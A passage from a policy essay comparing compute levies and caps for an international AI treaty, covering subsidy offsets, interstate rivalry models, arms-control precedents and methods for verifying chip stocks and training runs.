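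A government could also compensate its laboratories by relaxing other requirements, as Gordon expects governments to do with pollution rules. It might demand fewer safety tests from companies that complained about the levy, or overlook their late incident reports. These concessions would cost the treasury almost nothing and would not appear in any budget, and they could make AI development more dangerous than it was before the treaty.

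### Counting what comes back

The most direct remedy is to count refunds when judging whether a state has complied. The closest model is the OECD's *Effective Carbon Rates 2025* (2025), which combines carbon taxes, permit prices and fuel duties in 79 countries into a price per ton. Dominioni (2022), in *Pricing carbon effectively*, suggests that a group of countries could commit to a minimum effective price of this kind, which he hopes would bring finance ministries into climate policy. He concedes that the countries would first have to agree on a method. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) subtracts fossil fuel subsidies and adjusts for how well each instrument reduces emissions, while the OECD's main rate does neither.

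The OECD also has a net rate, but it deducts only payments that lower the pre-tax price of fossil fuels. A similar measure for compute might count the $30 million electricity discount in the data-centre example. It would leave out the grant, the property tax relief and the overpriced contract, which together come to $70 million.

Free permits can make the average price firms pay much lower than the headline price. In the countries the OECD studied, the price of emitting one more ton under permit schemes was about €14 in the electricity sector and €37 in industry. After accounting for free permits, firms paid an average of €1.26 per ton in electricity and €5.20 in industry. They still had a reason to cut emissions, because they could sell any permits they did not use. But a company deciding whether to build a new plant considers the total cost, which the free permits had reduced. Most decisions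 about AI compute are of this kind, since the main choice is whether to build the data centre. Treaty inspectors would therefore have to check average costs as well as the rate on the next unit.

More than two thirds of the emissions under permit schemes now fall under systems that set targets for emissions per unit of output, so a firm that produces more is allowed to emit more. Firms still have a reason to produce more cleanly, but little reason to produce less. The equivalent for AI would be to refund the levy in proportion to the services a laboratory sells. That would reward laboratories for getting more out of each computing operation, and this kind of progress makes any compute threshold outdated.

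In *Alternatives to Kyoto*, Cooper (2007) wanted the IMF to look for offsetting tax changes during its annual reviews of each country's economy. Panels like those of the World Trade Organization (WTO) would judge suspected violations and publicise serious ones. The IMF already reviews almost every country, but not Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and is not a member. Victor doubted that governments would accept a body able to inspect and model their tax policies, because it would be too powerful and intrusive.

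Governments can offset a levy without hiding it, because legislatures pass data-centre subsidies openly and defend them as job creation. Cooper argued that cheating would be hard to hide because so many officials would have to take part, which may be true of failing to collect the tax but doesn't apply to offsetting it. To identify offsetting, the IMF would have to decide whether Virginia, for example, would have extended its data-centre tax exemption without the levy. Gordon thinks it is practically impossible to work out what each policy would otherwise have been. In the United States, much of the support also comes from state governments, which would not be parties to the treaty.

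Negotiators would also have to decide whether subsidies that predate the treaty count. Cooper wanted the carbon tax to come on top of existing taxes and subsidies, so that only later changes would count. Under that rule, governments would have a strong reason to increase their support for data centres during negotiations, much as they would buy chips early to earn a larger quota. If existing subsidies counted, India and some Chinese provinces would start with a net levy well below zero, and their governments would have to withdraw popular programmes before the levy had any effect.

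### Duties on subsidised exports

WTO rules already let a country charge a countervailing duty, an import tariff that offsets a foreign subsidy. Cooper wanted to use these duties against countries that seriously violated a carbon tax agreement. Copeland finds that they only partly work, because they apply to exports while the subsidy also covers goods sold at home. Suppose a government subsidises steel by $3 a ton, and home supply, home demand and foreign imports all respond equally strongly to price. With no duty, the world price falls by $1, and producers are $2 a ton better off. With a foreign duty of $3, the price falls by $2. Producers still gain $1 a ton, so they make more steel than they would without the subsidy.

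Countervailing duties would be even weaker for AI because they apply to goods, and customs officers have no shipment to tax when a foreign customer uses a chatbot over the internet. A laboratory can also train a dangerous model without selling anything abroad. Copeland finds that existing trade law offers almost no remedy for subsidies to things that do not cross borders.

Copeland also considers a broader promise, under which a government could use any domestic policy as long as its emissions stayed at the level the agreed tax should have produced. In the two-state example, each state would charge 4 and guarantee that its firms used no more than 6 units. In theory this completely removes the temptation to cancel the tax, but he admits that it looks very much like an emissions target. Other countries might also be slow to complain about a breach. A government that loses export sales knows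 it has been cheated, while the harm from extra emissions is spread across the world, and each country would prefer that another brought the case.

### Taxing states or raising the rate

Hoel (1993), in *Harmonization of carbon taxes in international climate agreements*, discusses an alternative in which governments themselves pay a tax in proportion to their countries' emissions. In the two-state example, an international body could charge each state 2 for every unit its firms used, equal to the harm that unit does to the other state, and return the money as a fixed payment of 12 to each state. Each state would then face a cost of 4 per unit, 2 from the charge and 2 from its own harm, and would want its firms to use 6 units. It could still subsidize them, but it would lose money if they used more than 6.

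The weakness of this plan is political. The IPCC's *Other Policies and Instruments* points out that states would have to agree on how to share the revenue, which they avoid when each keeps its own. The United States has already fought the shipping fund partly because the money would go to an international body. The body would also need a reliable figure for each state's total compute, and the parties could use that figure to enforce a national quota instead.

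The last remedy is to expect refunds and set the levy higher. In Copeland's model, the best levy depends on how closely the available subsidies can match the effect of a cut in the levy. The variable *k* measures this, from 0 if subsidies cannot increase compute to 1 if they have the same effect as the cut. In the two-state example, the best levy is 2 + 2/(1 − *k*), which is 4 if subsidies have no effect, 6 if *k* is one half and 22 if it is 0.9. Since *k* differs between countries, so does the best levy, and negotiators would lose the single rate that made a price treaty attractive.

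If *k* is 1, the state can refund the levy on every hour of chip use, and raising the rate does not reduce that use. The state would pay back 2 of a levy of 4, or 38 of a levy of 40. Its firms would face a net levy of 2 in both cases and use 8 units. Negotiators could ban rebates tied directly to chips or their electricity use, which would be easier to define than a ban on every form of help. States would then have to rely on clumsier subsidies, and a higher levy would have some effect.

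## What rivalry between states does to each instrument

The two governments in the last example refunded half the levy because each suffered only half the harm that its firms caused. Neither wanted its firms to use more compute than they would have with no levy. A government with a dangerous rival may want its firms to use more, because it cares about having more compute than the rival as well as about what the compute can do.

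### Why a lead matters

A positional stake is what a state gains from being ahead of a rival, apart from what it gains from the technology itself. Software that reads hospital scans is just as useful to patients if every other country has it too, while software that breaks into computer networks is worth most to a government whose rival has nothing as good. In the policy paper *2028* (2026), the American AI company Anthropic gives the example of its Mythos Preview model, which can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks by itself. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get deeper into critical American infrastructure.

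States can end up racing for such leads even when they only want to be safe. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains why. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure, so those states take steps of their own, and everyone ends up poorer and no safer. American and Chinese views of AI fit this pattern. According to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A 2026 commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American debate on chip exports as one over how to stay dominant and stop China from catching up. A Chinese official who believes that has little reason to pause either.

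Climate policy has no close counterpart to the rivalry between states over AI. A government may fear that its steel mills will move to countries with cheaper energy, but it does not fear conquest by a neighbour that burns more coal. Rising seas threaten the survival of some island states, but the cause is the world's total emissions, not one country's lead over another. Climate economists could therefore assume that states resist cutting emissions because it is expensive. AI negotiators would also have to deal with governments that would pay for more computing than their own firms want.

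Jervis showed that states cooperate more readily when a betrayed state loses little, when the betrayer gains little, and when both would suffer badly if cooperation failed. The prospect of a decisive lead in AI makes betrayal more tempting and more frightening, but the prospect of an AI that nobody can control encourages cooperation, because such an AI would hurt both rivals.

### A levy between rivals

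In the two-state example, suppose that each unit of lead is also worth 4 to the state that is ahead and costs the other state 4. When firms already use *x* units, one more earns them 10 − *x* and harms their own state by 2, as before, but it now also improves the state's position by 4. The state therefore wants its firms to use 12 units. They would stop at 10 on their own, so the government has to pay them 2 per unit. If a treaty obliges it to charge a levy of 4 per unit, it has to pay them 6 per unit to get the same result.

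| What the states do | Compute in A | Compute in B | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy and no subsidy | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both keep to 6 units | 6 | 6 | 18 | 18 |
| Both charge 4 and pay back 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A goes to 12 units | 12 | 6 | 36 | −18 |

When both governments subsidise their firms, neither gets ahead, and both end up worse off than if neither had done so. As in the example without rivalry, raising the levy rate would not help, because each state would pay the increase back to its firms.

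In general, a state wants its firms to face a net levy equal to the harm the state itself suffers minus the value it puts on a unit of lead. Here that is 2 − 4, a subsidy of 2. If a unit of lead were worth only 1, the state would keep a net levy of 1 and its firms would use 9 units. A treaty levy would still add nothing, but compute would stay below the untaxed level. Nobody has measured what a lead in AI is worth to a government, or how much of the danger governments think falls on their own countries.

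Rivalry can also make the leading country unwilling to sign. In the earlier example of quotas, country A used 75 units of compute and country B used 15. If a levy cut both by a fifth, A would use 60 and B would use 12. A would still use five times as much compute as B, but its lead would have shrunk from 60 units to 48. A government that cares about the size of the gap would have reason to object, even though the ratio is unchanged. A cap that cut both countries by a fifth would raise the same objection.

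A levy does even less when the state buys the compute itself. Suppose a defence ministry spends $1 billion on computing and owes a 10% levy. It pays $100 million to the treasury, the legislature adds $100 million to the ministry's budget, and the ministry buys as much as before at no net cost to the state. The levy would slow the ministry only if its budget stayed fixed, and legislatures seldom refuse money for a project they believe a rival is also pursuing.

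Governments may take a larger part in AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI its top recommendation, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a mechanism that relies on a voluntary regulator, and lists as an open problem that such government programmes could bypass it.

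### A cap between rivals

Suppose instead that the treaty limits each state to 6 units. A state that keeps to its limit cannot use a subsidy to raise its compute, so a state that wants 12 units has to cheat or leave. If it cheats and its rival does not notice, it gains 36 instead of 18. If the rival finds out and also goes to 12, both get nothing. If the chance of discovery is *p*, a state that cheats can expect 36(1 − *p*), so it does at least as well by complying only if *p* is at least one half.

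The same threshold applies without rivalry. A state that cheated would then use 8 units, gain 2 if it went undetected and lose 2 if the other state matched it. With the positional stake, it gains or loses 18. The complying state also loses 36 instead of 4 if a breach goes undetected. A government could therefore reasonably sign the climate version with a mediocre inspection system but refuse the AI version with the same system.

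The one-half figure assumes that matching the cheat wipes out everything it gained. If the cheat keeps part of its advantage, inspectors must be more likely to catch it. If it still ends up with 12 after its rival responds, complying is the better choice only if the chance of discovery is at least three quarters. If it ends up with 18 or more, even certain discovery will not deter it. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, makes a similar point in *Proving the Negative* (2026). If inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model, it is too late for anyone to respond.

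A cap and a levy both need good verification. But unless the treaty banned subsidies, rivalry would defeat a levy even with perfect verification, because a government could openly use them to offset the levy without breaking its promise.

These figures describe a national quota. Under a run ceiling, rivals would still compete through better algorithms, more runs below the limit and wider use of finished systems, but neither could get ahead by training a much larger model than the other. If governments believe one enormous run will produce the decisive lead, a ceiling does more than a quota to reduce what each could gain by getting ahead. It also requires the leader to give up more, and Daley notes that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to join even an agreement to give warning of large runs.

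### Does dearer compute make developers safer?

A levy might still be useful if it made developers more careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models whether it would. In the model, all developers buy compute at the same time and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case everyone suffers a loss.

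Doubling the compute spent on performance multiplies performance by 2^β, and doubling the compute spent on safety multiplies safety by 2^α. Better systems are harder to keep safe, so 1% more performance reduces safety by about θ%. Jensen and colleagues measure safety as the odds that a developer avoids a disaster. They found that when developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller.

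For example, if α and β are both 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a levy then makes each halve its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 2, that chance falls to about 7%, because the weaker systems are easier to control and this outweighs the loss of safety work. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to about 12%.

People who fear superintelligence mostly expect safety to become much harder as systems improve, and if they are right, the model supports a levy. But nobody knows the value of θ. Jensen and colleagues say that researchers have studied the effect of compute on safety far less than its effect on performance. They also cite work in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. They offer this as a possible case where cheaper compute would be safer.

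The model is heavily simplified. It assumes that compute is the only input, that developers cannot enter or quit the race, and that they buy compute only once. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the equations exactly, so they calculated the outcome for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held in all of them. The model also assumes an outsider controls the price of compute, whereas rival governments would try to change it.

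In the results on subsidies, a large enough subsidy to one developer leaves the others unable to compete, so that developer can be as careful as it likes. A modest subsidy can increase the danger, because the others cut corners to keep up. Two governments that each refunded the levy to their own laboratories would give neither side an overwhelming advantage, so they would not get the benefit of a large subsidy.

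In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the paper, Jensen concludes that changing prices is not "an especially promising way" to improve safety. He thinks taxes or discounts that depend on conduct, such as a lower price for developers who pass a safety audit, are probably much better. A common levy could include such a discount, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as passing, and a government that wanted to help its laboratories could appoint lenient auditors.

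### What the levy's supporters can reply

Supporters of a levy can object that the two-state example overstates how much control governments have. Private companies own most of the world's AI compute and decide how much more to build. They care about profit, not their country's position, unless a government pays them to. Faivre and Cen list slower investment among the drawbacks of taxing AI, since a tax makes systems more expensive to develop, but slower investment is the purpose of a treaty meant to slow dangerous development.

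Governments also have finite budgets. At 12 units, each government in the example collects 48 from the levy and pays out 72, so taxpayers must cover the other 24. If firms in a real country spent $500 billion a year on AI computing and the levy were 20%, a government that paid back 30% of that spending would need $50 billion a year beyond the levy revenue, and its legislature might well object.

But refunding exactly what the levy raises leaves the treasury no worse off than having no treaty. So the budget argument is a good reason to doubt that compute would rise above the untaxed level, though a weak reason to expect it to fall far below. Finance ministries would prefer to keep the money, but the companies would lobby hard to get it back. Faivre and Cen expect wealthy, technically skilled AI firms to have more influence over a tax's design than the scattered people the tax should benefit.

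The best argument for a levy between rivals is that it slows all of them by an amount they can see. A published rate of 20% raises everyone's costs by 20%. No government has to accept an inferior quota or let foreign inspectors into a data centre that also serves its armed forces. A moderate levy could work this way while AI is mainly a commercial business and governments do not yet subsidise it heavily. It would become less useful as governments came to see AI as a military matter, because they would then watch each other's net support for AI, which is much harder to see than the rate.

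### A lead instead of a treaty

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that the United States should not sign either kind of agreement. They think China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone slowed down. They say American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.

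They would rather Washington and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that these advantages have a half-life of five to ten years. In the meantime, they want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible.

Anthropic also wants tighter export controls, which it thinks could secure America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Part of its argument is that if Chinese and American laboratories were level, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety precautions, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic competes with the laboratories that these controls hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. It is still open to cooperation. It expects safety talks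 with China to go best when America is far ahead, and it has since called for a verifiable mechanism to pace AI development as soon as possible.

In the Jensen model, an overwhelming advantage for one developer makes everyone safer, which partly supports Anthropic's position. But the controls would not give any single company such an advantage. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be racing one another, and in the model, close competitors cut corners on safety and a small lead can be worse than none.

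The lead may not be secure. Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly governments enforce the current chip controls. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations that had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg treat these cases as evidence that nobody could enforce a treaty and as a reason to tighten the controls. But a government that learns to police chips well enough for an embargo can use most of the same methods to police a treaty.

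Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he adds that tighter chip controls would make cooperation harder, especially if a treaty relied on verification devices built into chips. His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they spread slowly, and electricity took decades to transform armies. Anthropic had already argued that a government could field new military capabilities within weeks. If Ding is right, a lead of a year or two is worth much less than both governments believe, and any agreement between them would be easier to keep.

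Katzke and Futerman take the opposite approach in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They accept, for the sake of argument, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that other nuclear powers would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it was finished. Like Scher, they point out that a system no one could control would endanger its makers too. Even if the makers kept control, the few people in charge would have enough power to overthrow their own democracy.

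They conclude that both states would rather hold back together than race. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. Racing alone was worth twice as much as mutual restraint in the earlier two-state example, but here it is worth a fifth as much. Most of the disagreement about treaties is over which example is closer to the truth, and neither set of numbers was measured.

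Katzke and Futerman also show how a sensible government might still race. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States did not. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build superintelligence. A treaty could change that decision if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

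*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would pause out of self-interest. In the model, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe. When two states are nearly level, each races because it fears the other will, unless they think catastrophe would be much worse than losing. If catastrophe looks bad enough and one state is far ahead, the leader can pause safely, and the laggard has too little chance of winning to justify the risk of racing. Between these extremes, a leader may pause while its rival races to overtake it, or both may want to pause but need assurance that the other will. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause today, but expect more as fear of losing control grows.

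The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that the two governments need a shared interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an uncontrolled American model could threaten it. Before the September talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called in a post for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition. Negotiators would find that distinction hard to draw, since the same model can be both. It is still the right one for a treaty, because states can agree to reduce a danger they share, whereas any gain in relative position for one is a loss for the other.

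### How arms treaties limit weapons

Dodge and Hochberg call it a category error to treat AI as something states can count and cap like missiles. The history of arms control does suggest that rivals who agree on limits choose numbers and types. In 1817 the United States and Britain limited the warships each could keep on the Great Lakes. The 1922 naval treaty set its ratios in tons. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned a whole class of them, and a 1990 treaty allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each in Europe. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each until it expired in February 2026.

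No major arms-control treaty has limited weapons by taxing them. One of the nearest proposals was a tax on arms sales, which President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil suggested in 2003, but he wanted the money to fight hunger. Another came in 1973, when the UN General Assembly called on the five permanent members of the Security Council to cut their military budgets by 10%. They did not. The difficulty of comparing countries' military budgets hampered later work at the UN, and treaty officials would have similar difficulty comparing net levies.

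The main reason is probably that governments buy most heavy weapons, so a tax would move money between their own accounts. A tax can work within a country, where private citizens buy guns. In 1934 the United States imposed a tax of $200, roughly the price of a new machine gun, on each transfer of one, but exempted government agencies. The weapons precedent therefore counts much more against a levy on state-run AI projects than against one on private laboratories.

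Dodge and Hochberg also cite cheating by Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and by the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The Soviet record is mixed. Moscow signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections, and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Under the 1987 missile treaty, which allowed on-site inspections, the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. The United States left that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

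Katzke and Futerman agree with Dodge and Hochberg that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because civilian and military systems look alike and both spread throughout society. They expect limits on superintelligence projects to be more workable, since the economy would not yet depend on those projects and they would need the very largest data centres. On this reasoning, a quota on all of a country's compute would be much harder to agree on than a limit on the size of its largest training runs.

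The 1974 treaty limiting nuclear tests is a close parallel to such a ceiling. In 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests and the Soviet Union offered three, so they banned tests everywhere except underground, where seismologists could not always tell an explosion from an earthquake. In 1974 they agreed that no underground test should exceed 150 kilotons. Like a run ceiling, this limit was the same for both sides and did not restrict the number of tests. American officials accused Moscow of exceeding it for much of the 1980s, partly because they disagreed with other experts about how to convert seismic readings into kilotons. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two countries had measured explosions at each other's test sites and agreed on how to check the limit.

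## Checking compute and checking a levy

The United States and the Soviet Union could not bring their limit on nuclear tests into force until they agreed how to measure an explosion. Parties to an AI agreement would also need a way to check one another, and what inspectors examined would depend on what the parties had promised. Inspectors would count chips to check a quota on how many a state may hold. To check a run ceiling, they would also need to know what the chips had been used for. To check a levy, they would have to examine the government's accounts and, for most kinds of levy, still measure the computing.

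### Counting the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware and divided the inspectors' work into three tasks. Inspectors must follow newly made chips into monitored sites, find undeclared existing chips, and make sure nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden work.

Each government could begin by declaring its chips and sites and letting foreign inspectors in. The inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to confirm that nobody moved the chips afterward. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that governments could do this immediately with existing technology. The obstacle is political, because inspectors would have to enter buildings that are also used for commercial and military work.

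Factory records would cover new chips, because so few companies make them. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that advanced chips need. Inspectors could compare one company's books with another's. For example, if a chip needs eight stacks of memory and its maker has bought eight million, the maker should be able to account for about a million chips, allowing for waste. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to its data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed.

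Chips could also report roughly where they are. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets the reply within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The method works only if no other device can answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method against another state.

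The US Congress is considering such checks for exported chips in the Chip Security Act, which may become part of the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill may also require less than its name suggests. Laiba Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, pointed out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the Commerce Department could choose signals, inspections or another method, and that the text provides only for "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones.

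### How many chips have gone missing

American export controls are the largest test so far of how well governments can track AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists alleged had been smuggled, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each probably sold. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI assumed a share between 10% and 80%, with 25% as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate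 fraud.

Other estimates are broadly similar. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together.

The smugglers succeeded while only one side was trying to stop them, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Under a treaty, the Chinese government would promise to help trace the chips. But the other parties would depend on that help, and would need a separate check in case the government itself was hiding chips.

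Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to an owning company. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That million is an upper limit on how many chips anyone could be hiding, and many of them probably belong to ordinary small companies.

### Sites that nobody declared

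Inspectors can search for undeclared chips by looking for the buildings that hold them. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment visible in satellite images. In one test, an automated search of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all those below. Smaller sites look much like ordinary commercial buildings. Electricity records have the same limit, and inspectors could read them only if the power companies cooperated.

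These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a determined state might conceal one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that this gets harder as the site grows. A larger site needs more power, equipment and staff, any of which can reveal it. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than researchers can with public data.

Whether this is good enough depends on how low the parties set the run ceiling. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed proposals with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long a run at each ceiling would take at the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assumed in the MIRI agreement.

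| Run ceiling (operations) | On 1,000 H100s | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 3 years | 4 months | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

Breaking a ceiling of 10²⁷ would take either a site that satellites can probably find or several years, whereas a site too small to find could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ within days. MIRI's low ceiling is safer if dangerous systems need little computing, but inspectors would have to enforce it by accounting for chips rather than looking for buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend this in any case, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

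If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. A hidden stock of a million chips could not grow, and its share of the world's compute would shrink as capacity expanded. But it would become more dangerous each year, because better algorithms would let its owner do more with the same chips.

People who work at a site could report it, however small it was. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 to reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but a treaty could not rely on it in a country that punishes whistleblowers harshly.

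### What the declared chips are doing

A run ceiling also requires inspectors to check how states use their declared chips. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre records every job and inspectors check whether the jobs add up to the time its chips were available. A site with 10,000 H100s, for example, has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the recorded jobs come to 7.1 million, the other 100,000 would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ operations. That is below MIRI's ceiling, but the total from three such months in a row would exceed it. The gap would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10²⁷.

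The records might be false, so inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs. They could do this without seeing a laboratory's code if the data centre produced a fingerprint of its data, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal it. The laboratory would later take the original data to a neutral facility that both governments had secured. Computers there would check that the data matched the fingerprint and that the job was what the laboratory had said, and would report only the result.

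Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would take such fingerprints of everything entering or leaving a data centre. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. If a laboratory falsified one record in every thousand, checking 3,200 random records would expose it with 96% probability. Because the device covers only traffic with the outside world, it would not directly reveal a forbidden training run inside the building, though it should make it very hard to get the finished model out unnoticed.

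Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. Chips training a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions send out little more than text. If each group of 128 chips had only a slow link to the rest, it could still serve customers but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing any code. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper favours chips designed so that they cannot train models. Some companies already sell chips meant mainly for running finished models, but a determined state might manage to train models on them.

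Chips could allow more precise monitoring by recording what they computed and signing the record. Some chips already have features of this kind, but they were not designed to withstand tampering by a government that owns the data centre. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report of July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect new chips to take several years, because companies would have to design them, convince rival governments that they contain nothing secret, and sell enough of them to matter. They prefer devices outside the chip, such as monitors on network cables, which might take only months to build.

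| Method | What it can show | When governments could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Declared chips are where the owner said | Now, if states grant access |
| Factory and sales records | Where new chips went | Now for most makers |
| Signals that locate chips | Which region a chip is in | Soon against smugglers, later against states |
| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared sites | Now, above about 10 megawatts |
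| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Any kind of breach | Now, with uncertain results |
| Monitors on cables and power lines | Whether reported jobs match what the site did | Months to two years for a device, longer for a full system |
| Functions built into new chips | What each chip computed | Several years |

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports less certainty among experts, whose estimates for checks built into hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Cankaya and colleagues were still describing a design in June 2026, so most of the five years' work remains to be done.

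Until then, inspectors would have to combine imperfect methods. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six kinds of checks: features inside chips, monitors on networks, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think the three that rely on people are the closest to ready. If two methods each had an even chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch three quarters of violations, about the detection rate a cap between rivals needs when a cheat keeps part of its gain. But the methods that rely on people might fail together, since a government that can silence its engineers can also coach them for interviews.

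### Cooper's claim about taxes

Supporters of a common price have long argued that a tax is easier to check than a limit. Cooper (1998) thought anyone could see whether a country had introduced the tax. Checking whether the country collected the money would be harder, so he wanted the IMF to do this during its annual reviews and report to the treaty's monitoring body. Inspectors could also visit the largest taxpayers and the tax offices. Cooper later added that governments should open their revenue books and let the IMF question tax officials. In *The Case for Charges on Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009), he suggested that the IMF estimate how much each country ought to collect and compare that with actual revenue.

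The last step works for carbon because fuel can be traced through refineries, pipelines and customs records. An hour of computing leaves no comparable record when a laboratory uses its own chips. Suppose a state charges ten cents per chip-hour, and a site with 10,000 chips runs them 85% of the time. The site owes $612,000 for a 30-day month. If it reports 60%, it pays $432,000, and an inspector who knows only how many chips it has cannot detect the underreporting. The IMF would need a meter on the site, or at least its electricity records.

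A levy on use therefore requires much of the same monitoring as a cap. Inspectors would have to know where the chips were and how long they ran. They would need to know what the chips were computing only if the levy applied just to training, and they would then face the same problem as under a run ceiling.

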